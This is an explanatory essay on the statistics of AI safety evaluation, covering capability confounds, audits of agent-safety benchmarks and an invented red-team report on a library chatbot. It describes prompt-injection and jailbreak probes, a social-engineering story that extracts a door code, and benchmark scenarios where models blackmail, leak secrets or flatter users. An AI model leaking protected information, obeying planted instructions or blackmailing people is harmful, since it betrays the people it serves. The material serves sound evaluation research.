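Scores from different prompts and different judges can still correlate because some systems have more general capability, meaning overall skill at tasks such as reasoning, reading and recalling facts. A library chatbot built on a strong model will probably get the opening hours right more often than one built on a weak model. It may also be better at noticing that a visitor who asks for its instructions in French is trying to get the door code. If so, its reliability and safety scores will both be high, and the two scores will correlate across a panel of systems even if only general capability links them.

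### Partial correlation

Partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among systems of equal capability. We predict each score from capability with a straight line, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and correlate what is left. The result depends on the correlations between safety and reliability (r_SR), safety and capability (r_SC), and reliability and capability (r_RC).

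partial correlation = (r_SR − r_SC × r_RC) / √[(1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_RC²)]

Suppose safety and reliability correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability. Capability alone would make them correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which leaves 0.11. Capability also accounts for 49% of the variance in each score, so we divide by the remaining 0.51:

(0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.22

With 18 independent systems, the 95% interval around that 0.22 would run from about −0.30 to 0.63, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether safety and reliability were related after accounting for capability.

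Adjusting for capability can also raise a correlation. Suppose more capable chatbots are more reliable but less safe, because they give attackers better help, and capability has a correlation of 0.50 with reliability and −0.50 with safety. If safety and reliability are uncorrelated across the panel, their partial correlation is (0 + 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33. Among equally capable chatbots, the safer ones would tend to be more reliable, but differences in capability would hide this across the full panel.

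### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Much of the current concern about capability goes back to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They use that word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety, and measured how many safety benchmarks make this possible.

They put the models' results on 12 benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge, on the same scale and used the first principal component as each model's capability score. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the 26 chat models. They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer.

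| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
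| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top four rows look like additional capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues put about half of the safety benchmarks in this group. TruthfulQA is also in it, so the "truthfulness" factor from the eight-benchmark study may partly be a capability factor.

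Benchmarks that test whether a model can recognize something tend to track general capability, while those that record how it behaves often don't. For example, *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions, found little connection between that tendency and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, was also among the most likely to choose harm. But Ren's team warns against relying on the distinction between recognition and behavior without measuring a benchmark's correlation with capability, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures had often turned out wrong.

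The formula for a score can matter as much as the subject. Calibration, which is part of reliability, has two common measures. On the same test of academic knowledge, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and root-mean-square calibration error at only 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, and it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

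A chatbot that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09 and 0.24, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy.

A low correlation with capability may just be noise, and the correlations also change as models improve. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, notes that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how these benchmarks behave with current models.

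### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* describes a 2026 audit of whether one agent-safety score can substitute for another when a developer chooses a model. It extends a 12-model comparison in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), in which four benchmarks also ranked the models differently from one another. The auditors tested up to 22 models, released by nine developers in 2024 or 2025.

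The R-Judge benchmark gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether the agent's actions were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant instructions in the material an agent reads and check whether it obeys them. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models have AgentDojo results, which is too few to conclude much.

R-Judge's main score turned out to reward a model that doesn't judge at all. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

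F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than the program, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini recognized 97% of the safe records and scored 0.702, barely above the program. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the program scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

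Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognizes as safe, correlated at only 0.16. The correlation between specificity and MMLU had been 0.85 among the first nine models the auditors ran.

Another early result disappeared in the same way. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless behavior and avoiding harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the auditors drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of −0.64 with seven models is −0.94 to 0.22, so the trade-off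 was never well supported. The 0.02 is also imprecise, since leaving out one developer's models can shift it to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

### How incompetence changes a safety score

An agent that tries to do something harmful and fails gets credit for safety on AgentHarm. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, at 0.89. It also had the lowest R-Judge specificity, 0.04, so it called nearly every harmless record unsafe. Low capability may have raised its AgentHarm score, but it can't explain the scores in general. Mistral Nemo did about as badly as Llama on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm. The AgentHarm scores also had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate count of refusals.

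InjecAgent leaves out attempts in which the model's output is unusable, and weaker models produce more of those. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid output in only 116 of 300 attempts and resisted the attack in 32% of those 116. Its score would have been 74% if the auditors had counted the invalid attempts as safe, and 12% if they had counted them as successful attacks.

Incompetence can also make a model look dangerous. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some of the models answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

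A tester can avoid these problems by recording refusals, failed attempts and gibberish separately, and by checking whether the agent can do comparable harmless tasks. Benchmarks often omit the second check. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers 40 core benchmarks, 24 of which measure safety but not useful work.

### What remained after adjusting

The auditors compared the safety benchmarks with three outside tests: success at 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and safety on 50 forbidden prompts, each sent under three published jailbreak templates. They then calculated partial rank correlations that controlled for capability, measured as the average of each model's standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA. Each cell in the table covers 19 to 21 models.

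| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent robustness, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm safety, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

After adjusting for capability, the only correlation clearly distinguishable from chance is the 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. Resampling by developer gives an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence for that behavior. It isn't evidence of a general safety trait, because AgentHarm scores only weakly predicted blackmail and leaks. The adjustment probably changed the correlation little, since capability was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance.

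OpenAI models graded both tests, which could have inflated the agreement. When the auditors replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation was still 0.67. Among 17 models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.01 with refusing harmless requests, so a habit of refusing everything doesn't seem to explain the agreement. A more serious problem is that two models with jailbreak results had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 on safety, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and the interval would include zero.

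Task success is the audit's nearest equivalent to reliability, so the first column is the most relevant to whether safety and reliability scores are distinct. None of its three adjusted correlations differs significantly from zero, but the intervals are wide: −0.62 to 0.41 for R-Judge, −0.28 to 0.62 for InjecAgent and −0.79 to 0.23 for AgentHarm. A panel of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation only if that correlation is about 0.62 or larger. The auditors rightly do not treat these results as proof that safety and task success are separate.

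The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was also unstable. It went from −0.44 to −0.16 when the auditors added 19 newer models, and both intervals include zero. Models with similar capability, as measured by MMLU and GPQA, could behave very differently in these scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.19.

### The dispute over adjusting for capability

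If a developer replaces a model with a larger one that scores higher on ETHICS, adjusting for capability shows whether the score rose more than the extra capability would predict. If it didn't, the developer has little reason to claim credit for safety work. Ren and colleagues add that researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow, since developers will increase capability anyway.

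The objection to adjusting scores for capability is that capability may cause the property being measured, or even be part of it. Reliability means doing the assigned job correctly, and a chatbot that reads the library's timetable better does that job better. Suppose a weak chatbot gives the right hours 70% of the time when its capability predicts 60%, and a strong one does so 95% of the time when its capability predicts 97%. The weak chatbot has the higher adjusted score, but visitors should use the strong one. Safety can work the same way, since a chatbot that leaks fewer codes because it recognizes more tricks is safer against those tricks.

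Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) argue generally against adjustment in clinical psychology in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*. They warn that adjusting variables can distort them and their relations to other variables, and conclude that researchers would usually do better to define and measure things so that they don't need adjustment.

Whether adjusting for capability helps also depends on what causes what. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* advises against controlling for mediators, which are steps on the path from a cause to its effect, and colliders, which are variables that two other variables both influence. Capability could be either. If extra training makes chatbots safer by making them more capable, capability is a mediator, and adjusting for it will distort the estimate of how much the training helped. According to *Not always towards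 the null*, this mistake can reverse the direction of an estimated effect.

To see how capability can be a collider, suppose that cautious models lose marks on MMLU by refusing some biology questions, and careless models lose marks by ignoring the answer format. The capability score might then correlate at −0.50 with safety and 0.50 with reliability, even if safety and reliability are unrelated. Controlling for capability would give them a partial correlation of 0.33. The earlier example, where capable chatbots gave attackers better help, had the same correlations and the same result, but the adjustment revealed a real link there, whereas it creates a false one here. For this reason, *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* recommends that researchers state and defend a causal structure before they choose what to control for.

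Even when adjustment is the right choice, adjusting for a noisy measure of capability removes only part of its influence. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a score consistency of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. A larger sample makes the problem worse because it increases the statistical certainty of the false link.

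The same problem could explain the whole 0.22 in the opening example. If the capability score had a consistency of 0.82, true capability would account for 0.49 / 0.82 = 0.60, the entire correlation between safety and reliability. Using more questions would make the capability score less noisy, but wouldn't adjust for skills that the questions don't cover. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning but barely test planning or tool use, so an agent's skill at those could still affect the adjusted figures.

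### Choosing an adjustment and reporting both figures

A better-designed test can sometimes remove capability from a score without any adjustment. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy this way. A model first answers a neutral question about a fact, then faces a situation that gives it a reason to state something false. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, whether or not that answer was correct. For example, a library could ask its chatbot what time the library closed yesterday, then have a visitor request a note telling her boss that it was closed all day. A chatbot that had the hours wrong wouldn't lose honesty marks for that mistake.

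Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate on MASK (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Adjusting the honesty scores for capability would have removed much of this difference in honesty, which a buyer would want to know about.

If the evaluator can't design probes that capability doesn't affect, whether to adjust the score for capability depends on how the property is defined and what the score will be used for. For reliability and impact, the unadjusted score should come first, because capability is part of reliability and one of the main causes of impact. For safety, a buyer choosing a chatbot needs the unadjusted score, while someone judging a developer's safety work needs the adjusted one. Transparency has to be divided first, because a model's capability has no obvious effect on which documents its developer publishes but may well affect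 how accurately the model describes itself.

The evaluator should make this choice before seeing the correlations and build the capability measure from tests that contain no safety questions. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the first principal component of all their benchmarks, but 39 of the 56 they collected are about safety. That component might therefore include a general tendency to refuse, in which case subtracting it would remove some of what the evaluator wants to measure.

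An evaluator reporting a correlation between two properties should give it before and after controlling for capability, with an interval for each figure, and name the capability tests. In the opening example, for a library choosing from the whole market, the 0.60 means that more reliable chatbots are usually safer too. If the library is choosing between two equally capable chatbots, the 0.22 applies instead, and the more reliable one is only slightly more likely to be the safer one.

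## Deciding what each score may be said to show

Suppose a vendor wants to print "Safety: 96" in the brochure for its library chatbot. An evaluator can calculate correlations, with and without adjusting for capability, but whether the vendor should print that line also depends on what it means by "safety" and how buyers will use the number.

The psychometrician Michael Kane argued that researchers should validate a particular interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of AI evaluation in *Measurement to Meaning*. A score that doesn't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. In their example, an AI system's success on International Math Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that its mathematical reasoning has reached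 the level of a human expert.

Salaudeen's team also separates criteria, which we can observe directly, from constructs, which are abstract. "The chatbot gave out the door code in 10 of 200 attempts" is a claim about a criterion, so we can check it without a correlation. "The chatbot is safe" is a claim about a construct, so it needs convergent and discriminant evidence as well.

Kane describes four steps from a test result to a decision, each of which needs its own support. For "Safety: 96", the steps would be roughly:

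1. Scoring: the judge's verdicts on these transcripts are right.
2. Generalization: similar probes and another competent judge would give about the same score.
3. Extrapolation: the score reflects how the chatbot behaves with real visitors.
4. Decision: the score is a good enough reason to buy the chatbot.

*AgentStripes* (2026), which grades AI agents by maturity level, goes through the same four steps and states that it has evidence for only parts of the first two.

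Good evidence for each step of an argument isn't enough if the steps concern different things. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) recommends checking that the system, population, conditions, outcome and period match wherever an argument moves from one study to another. For instance, a vendor may have tested the underlying model, while the library uses that model with its own instructions and a search tool. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools worked. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

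In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to using the word "validity" for both the meaning of a score and its use, because they are different concerns that need different methods. For example, a library might reject a chatbot that costs too much, even if its safety score is meaningful. An evaluator can address this objection by treating "suitable for this library" as a separate claim from what the score means.

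### Claims, evidence and wording

Official guidance offers little help with this step. A best-practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out both red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends starting from the exact inference someone wants to draw. Before testing, the evaluator can write down each claim, the evidence it needs and the result that would refute it.

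| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gave out the code in this conversation | The transcript, checked against the real code | The code in the transcript is an invented one |
| It fails about 5% of attacks like these | A fixed set of probes, the number of attempts, and human checks on the judge | New probes from the same source give a clearly different rate |
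| It resists these attacks better than a rival does | The same attempts on both, and a judge that is equally accurate on both | The rival does as well or better after correction for the judge's errors |
| The score measures safety | Agreement with scores from other prompts and another judge | Two scores that both repeat well but hardly agree |
| The safety and reliability scores carry different information | Separate definitions, and a matrix with at least two methods | A correlation close to 1 between the properties, with a narrow interval |
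| The chatbot is safe enough for this library | A limit on acceptable harm, and evidence from the library's own setup | Harm above that limit in a trial |

Reynolds sorts claims into supported, defeated and unresolved. Evaluators can easily mistake an unresolved claim for a defeated one, or for a supported one if they like it. Across 18 systems, safety and reliability scores had a correlation of 0.45, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.76, so the claim that they carry different information is unresolved. A claim's category determines what the vendor may print.

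| Claim | If supported | If unresolved | If defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score measures safety | "Safety: 95" | "Resisted 95% of these attacks; no second method tried" | "Resisted 95% of these attacks; another safety test disagreed" |
| The two scores carry different information | "Safety" and "Reliability" as separate scores | "Two scores that may overlap" | One combined score |
| The chatbot is safe enough for this library | "Suitable for this library with these settings" | "No evidence yet from this library" | "Unsuitable", with the reason |

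*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also uses a three-grade rubric to assess studies. A study can get the top grade for construct validity without convergent evidence if it is too novel to have any and its authors acknowledge this. That's reasonable for new research but too lenient for a brochure, because admitting that nobody has tried a second method doesn't make "safety" a more accurate name for the score.

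### One product report, before and after

The vendor in this invented example ran 50 hostile probes in four variations each, for a total of 200 attempts. One judge read every transcript four times to check whether the chatbot had followed its instructions, been open about its limits, avoided harm, and given an answer unlikely to cause trouble. The vendor called the four pass rates reliability, transparency, safety and impact, and averaged them into a grade of A. The library then asked an evaluator to go through the transcripts.

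The safety score still supports a narrower claim. The judge flagged eight leaks of the door code, and librarians confirmed six; in the other two, the chatbot had made up a code. The librarians also read 48 of the 192 transcripts that had passed and found one leak that the judge had missed because the chatbot had spelled out the digits. That suggests about four missed leaks in all, for a total of ten, or 5% of attempts. The estimate is rough, since a second missed leak in the sample would have raised the total to 14. But five of the seven confirmed leaks followed the caretaker story, so the vendor can start by fixing how the chatbot responds to it.

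The reliability score needs a new name because it records whether the chatbot followed its instructions under attack, which largely repeats the safety result. For evidence of reliability, the evaluator sent 100 ordinary visitor questions, five times each. The chatbot answered correctly 88% of the time and got all five answers right on 79 of the questions. These results also show that the chatbot doesn't keep the code secret by refusing everything.

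For transparency, the evaluator could use only the 40 attempts that asked the chatbot whether it had hidden instructions, because the library could not check anything else the chatbot said about itself. The chatbot answered accurately in 34 of them. The rest of the evidence had to come from documents. The vendor had published the name of the underlying model and a privacy policy, but not the training data sources or any test results.

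The impact score has to be dropped because the judge guessed at consequences that nobody had observed. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that Meimandi and colleagues found a similar gap in AI agent testing, where the tests systematically fail to support the productivity claims that people base on them. To measure impact, the library would need a field trial that records what visitors actually do. In field tests for its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) asked people how likely they were to cook a meal that an AI application had recommended. Their answers are closer to impact than a judge's guess, but they still show only an intention.

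| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Safety: 96 | Gave out the door code in at least 7 of 200 hostile attempts; estimated total 10 (5%) |
| Reliability: 94 | Answered 88% of ordinary questions correctly; right all five times on 79 of 100 questions |
| Transparency: 91 | Accurate about having hidden instructions in 34 of 40 attempts; publishes its model's name and a privacy policy, but no training data sources or test results |
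| Impact: 93 | Not measured |
| Overall: 93.5, grade A | No overall score |
| "Four independent dimensions of trust" | No claim that the properties are separate, because the vendor tested only one chatbot |

The revised report is less impressive but more useful to a buyer, though it still doesn't settle whether to buy. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that decision makers fix the risk they will accept in advance, demand stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater, and publish their reasons. Two libraries could reasonably read the same report and decide differently. A 5% failure rate under attack may be acceptable if the staff room contains nothing valuable. It probably isn't if the room leads to the rare books, though that library could also remove the code from the chatbot's instructions.

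### Finding faults and measuring levels

The seven confirmed leaks would still be evidence even if the vendor's four scores correlated perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", in which testers look for examples of bad behavior without trying to measure how common it is. A single leak disproves the claim that the chatbot never gives out the code, which no number of passes could prove.

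Testers can use a clean result to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each attempt independently makes the system fail with probability p, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, which is about 3/n. After 200 attempts without a leak, the true failure rate could still be 1.5%. If the four variations of each probe always succeed or fail together, the 200 attempts count as only 50, and the limit rises to 5.8%. If the judge also misses half of all leaks, that limit roughly doubles.

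These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the probe set. A visitor may invent a story that no tester thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed test only known, predefined risks, and that just 34% specify which risks they leave out. A clean result on such a benchmark may mean only that the testers didn't test for the failures the system has.

Yu and colleagues also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in actual use. This makes sense for the range of faults, because real visitors will find some that the testers missed. But the chatbot may fail less often in use than on the benchmark. If 5% of attacks succeed but only 1% of conversations contain an attack, the code leaks in 0.05% of conversations. Yu and colleagues recommend calling benchmark results "observed frequency" instead of "probability", which would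 discourage readers from confusing these two rates.

Finding faults and measuring a level require different test plans. A tester looking for faults should follow up on whatever works. Suppose the caretaker story succeeds, so the tester writes 100 more versions, and 40 succeed. The confirmed failure rate rises from 7 in 200 (3.5%) to 47 in 300 (16%), though the chatbot hasn't changed. To measure a level, or to correlate levels across a panel, a tester has to choose the probes in advance and give every system the same ones. An automated tool can do both jobs if it keeps their results separate.

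Repairs cause a similar problem. After the vendor fixes how the chatbot responds to the caretaker story, rerunning the old probes will show whether the fix worked, but the improved pass rate will exaggerate how much safer the chatbot has become. The evaluator needs new probes to measure the improvement in safety.

### The case for broad probe sets

Defenders of broad probe sets can accept all this and still want four scores and a total. They can argue that the correlations matter less than critics think, because closely correlated properties can still be distinct. This is true, and the distinction can matter to a buyer. If safety and reliability correlate at 0.9 across a panel of chatbots, the spread in safety among equally reliable chatbots is still √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 of the spread across the whole panel. A few chatbots could be much less safe than their reliability suggests.

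But a tester can report such differences only if the scores are precise enough to show them, and in education they often aren't. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, describe a test that Haberman devised for separate scores from one exam. For a mathematics score, for instance, it checks whether that score or the exam total better estimates what the person's mathematics score would be without noise. If the total does, the separate score adds nothing. In a survey of 25 exams, 16 had no separate scores that passed, although several of those exams reported them. Of the four subject scores on an exam for primary school teachers, only mathematics passed.

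We can apply the same test to four AI scores that each have a consistency of 0.75 and all correlate with one another at r. A score's consistency is also the share of the variance in its noise-free version that it predicts, so the safety score predicts 75%. The total of all four predicts

(0.75 + 3r)² / [0.75 × (4 + 12r)]

If the scores correlate at 0.47, as in the invented library matrix, the total score predicts 65% of the variance in noise-free safety, so the separate safety score is worth reporting. At a correlation of 0.70, the total predicts 87% and is a better guide to noise-free safety than the safety score itself.

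Haberman's test doesn't show what the separate scores measure, because the noise-free version of a score still contains the judge's bias. In the single-method example, the scores would pass the test whether the properties were closely related or unrelated. Passing therefore justifies reporting four separate scores, but not labelling them reliability, transparency, safety and impact.

A defender can also stop claiming that the scores measure separate properties and keep only the total. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. A library choosing among 40 chatbots could use a composite to pick ten for closer testing. It should also test a few of the rejected ones at random to check whether the screening excludes good products. If buyers have different priorities, a tester can publish the weights and let them substitute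 their own.

A composite score's formula has to suit its purpose. An average lets a good score make up for a dangerously bad one. NIST's ARIA pilot scored a meal-planning application for risks to validity and reliability from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The application scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The average would have been 4.16, but its overall score was 6.30, the worst of the three. The other two applications in the pilot's published examples also received their worst score as their overall score. Using the worst score suits a buyer who wants a warning, while an average suits one who can tolerate a weakness in one area, but neither formula makes the composite a measure of a single property.

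The most practical defense of using one set of automated probes is that a fuller study takes much more work. If an evaluator filled in the library matrix for 20 chatbots, with 50 answers behind each of the 12 scores, the study would need 12,000 grades, 4,000 of them from librarians. At five minutes each, the librarians would need about 330 hours, and the evaluator would also have to recruit visitors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. Such limits are a good reason to run a smaller study and make smaller claims, but not to assume that the larger study would have gone well.

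### A cheaper design

A smaller study can cover just safety and reliability, which probes can measure most directly. The evaluator tests the same 20 chatbots with two methods that differ as much as possible. For example, one method could use scripted single messages and the other longer chats written by a different author, with judges from different developers. Each method needs hostile probes for safety and ordinary tasks for reliability, in separate runs.

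This gives four scores per chatbot and six correlations, enough to apply Campbell and Fiske's first three rules and to estimate the correlation between the two properties. With 50 answers per score, the judges give 4,000 grades. For each property, people then regrade ten of each chatbot's answers, five from each method. These 400 grades take about 33 hours, a tenth of the time the librarians would spend in the full design. The evaluator can rerun part of each test to check whether the scores are consistent, and can take capability scores from public benchmarks.

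The design can expose serious problems, such as two safety scores that hardly agree, or safety and reliability scores that agree only when they come from the same method. But if the methods disagree, the evaluator can't tell whether the prompts or the judges caused the disagreement, because both changed at once. If the two judges share a bias, the properties will look more alike than they are, as in the earlier example with overlapping methods. The human grades can show how often each judge is wrong overall, but ten answers are too few to show whether it favors a particular chatbot. If a judge is wrong about 10% of the time, its measured error rate on ten answers has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

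A sample of twenty systems also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.05 to 0.72, and it would be wider if many of the chatbots used the same underlying models. The evaluator will therefore often have to report that it is unresolved whether the probes measure safety separately from reliability. The study also provides no evidence about transparency or impact, which still have to be assessed from documents and field data.

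A library that wants to check one chatbot may not have the resources to do even this. It can still publish counts like those in the revised product report, along with the number of attempts, the source of the probes and the share of verdicts that people checked, without making any claim about whether the properties are separate.
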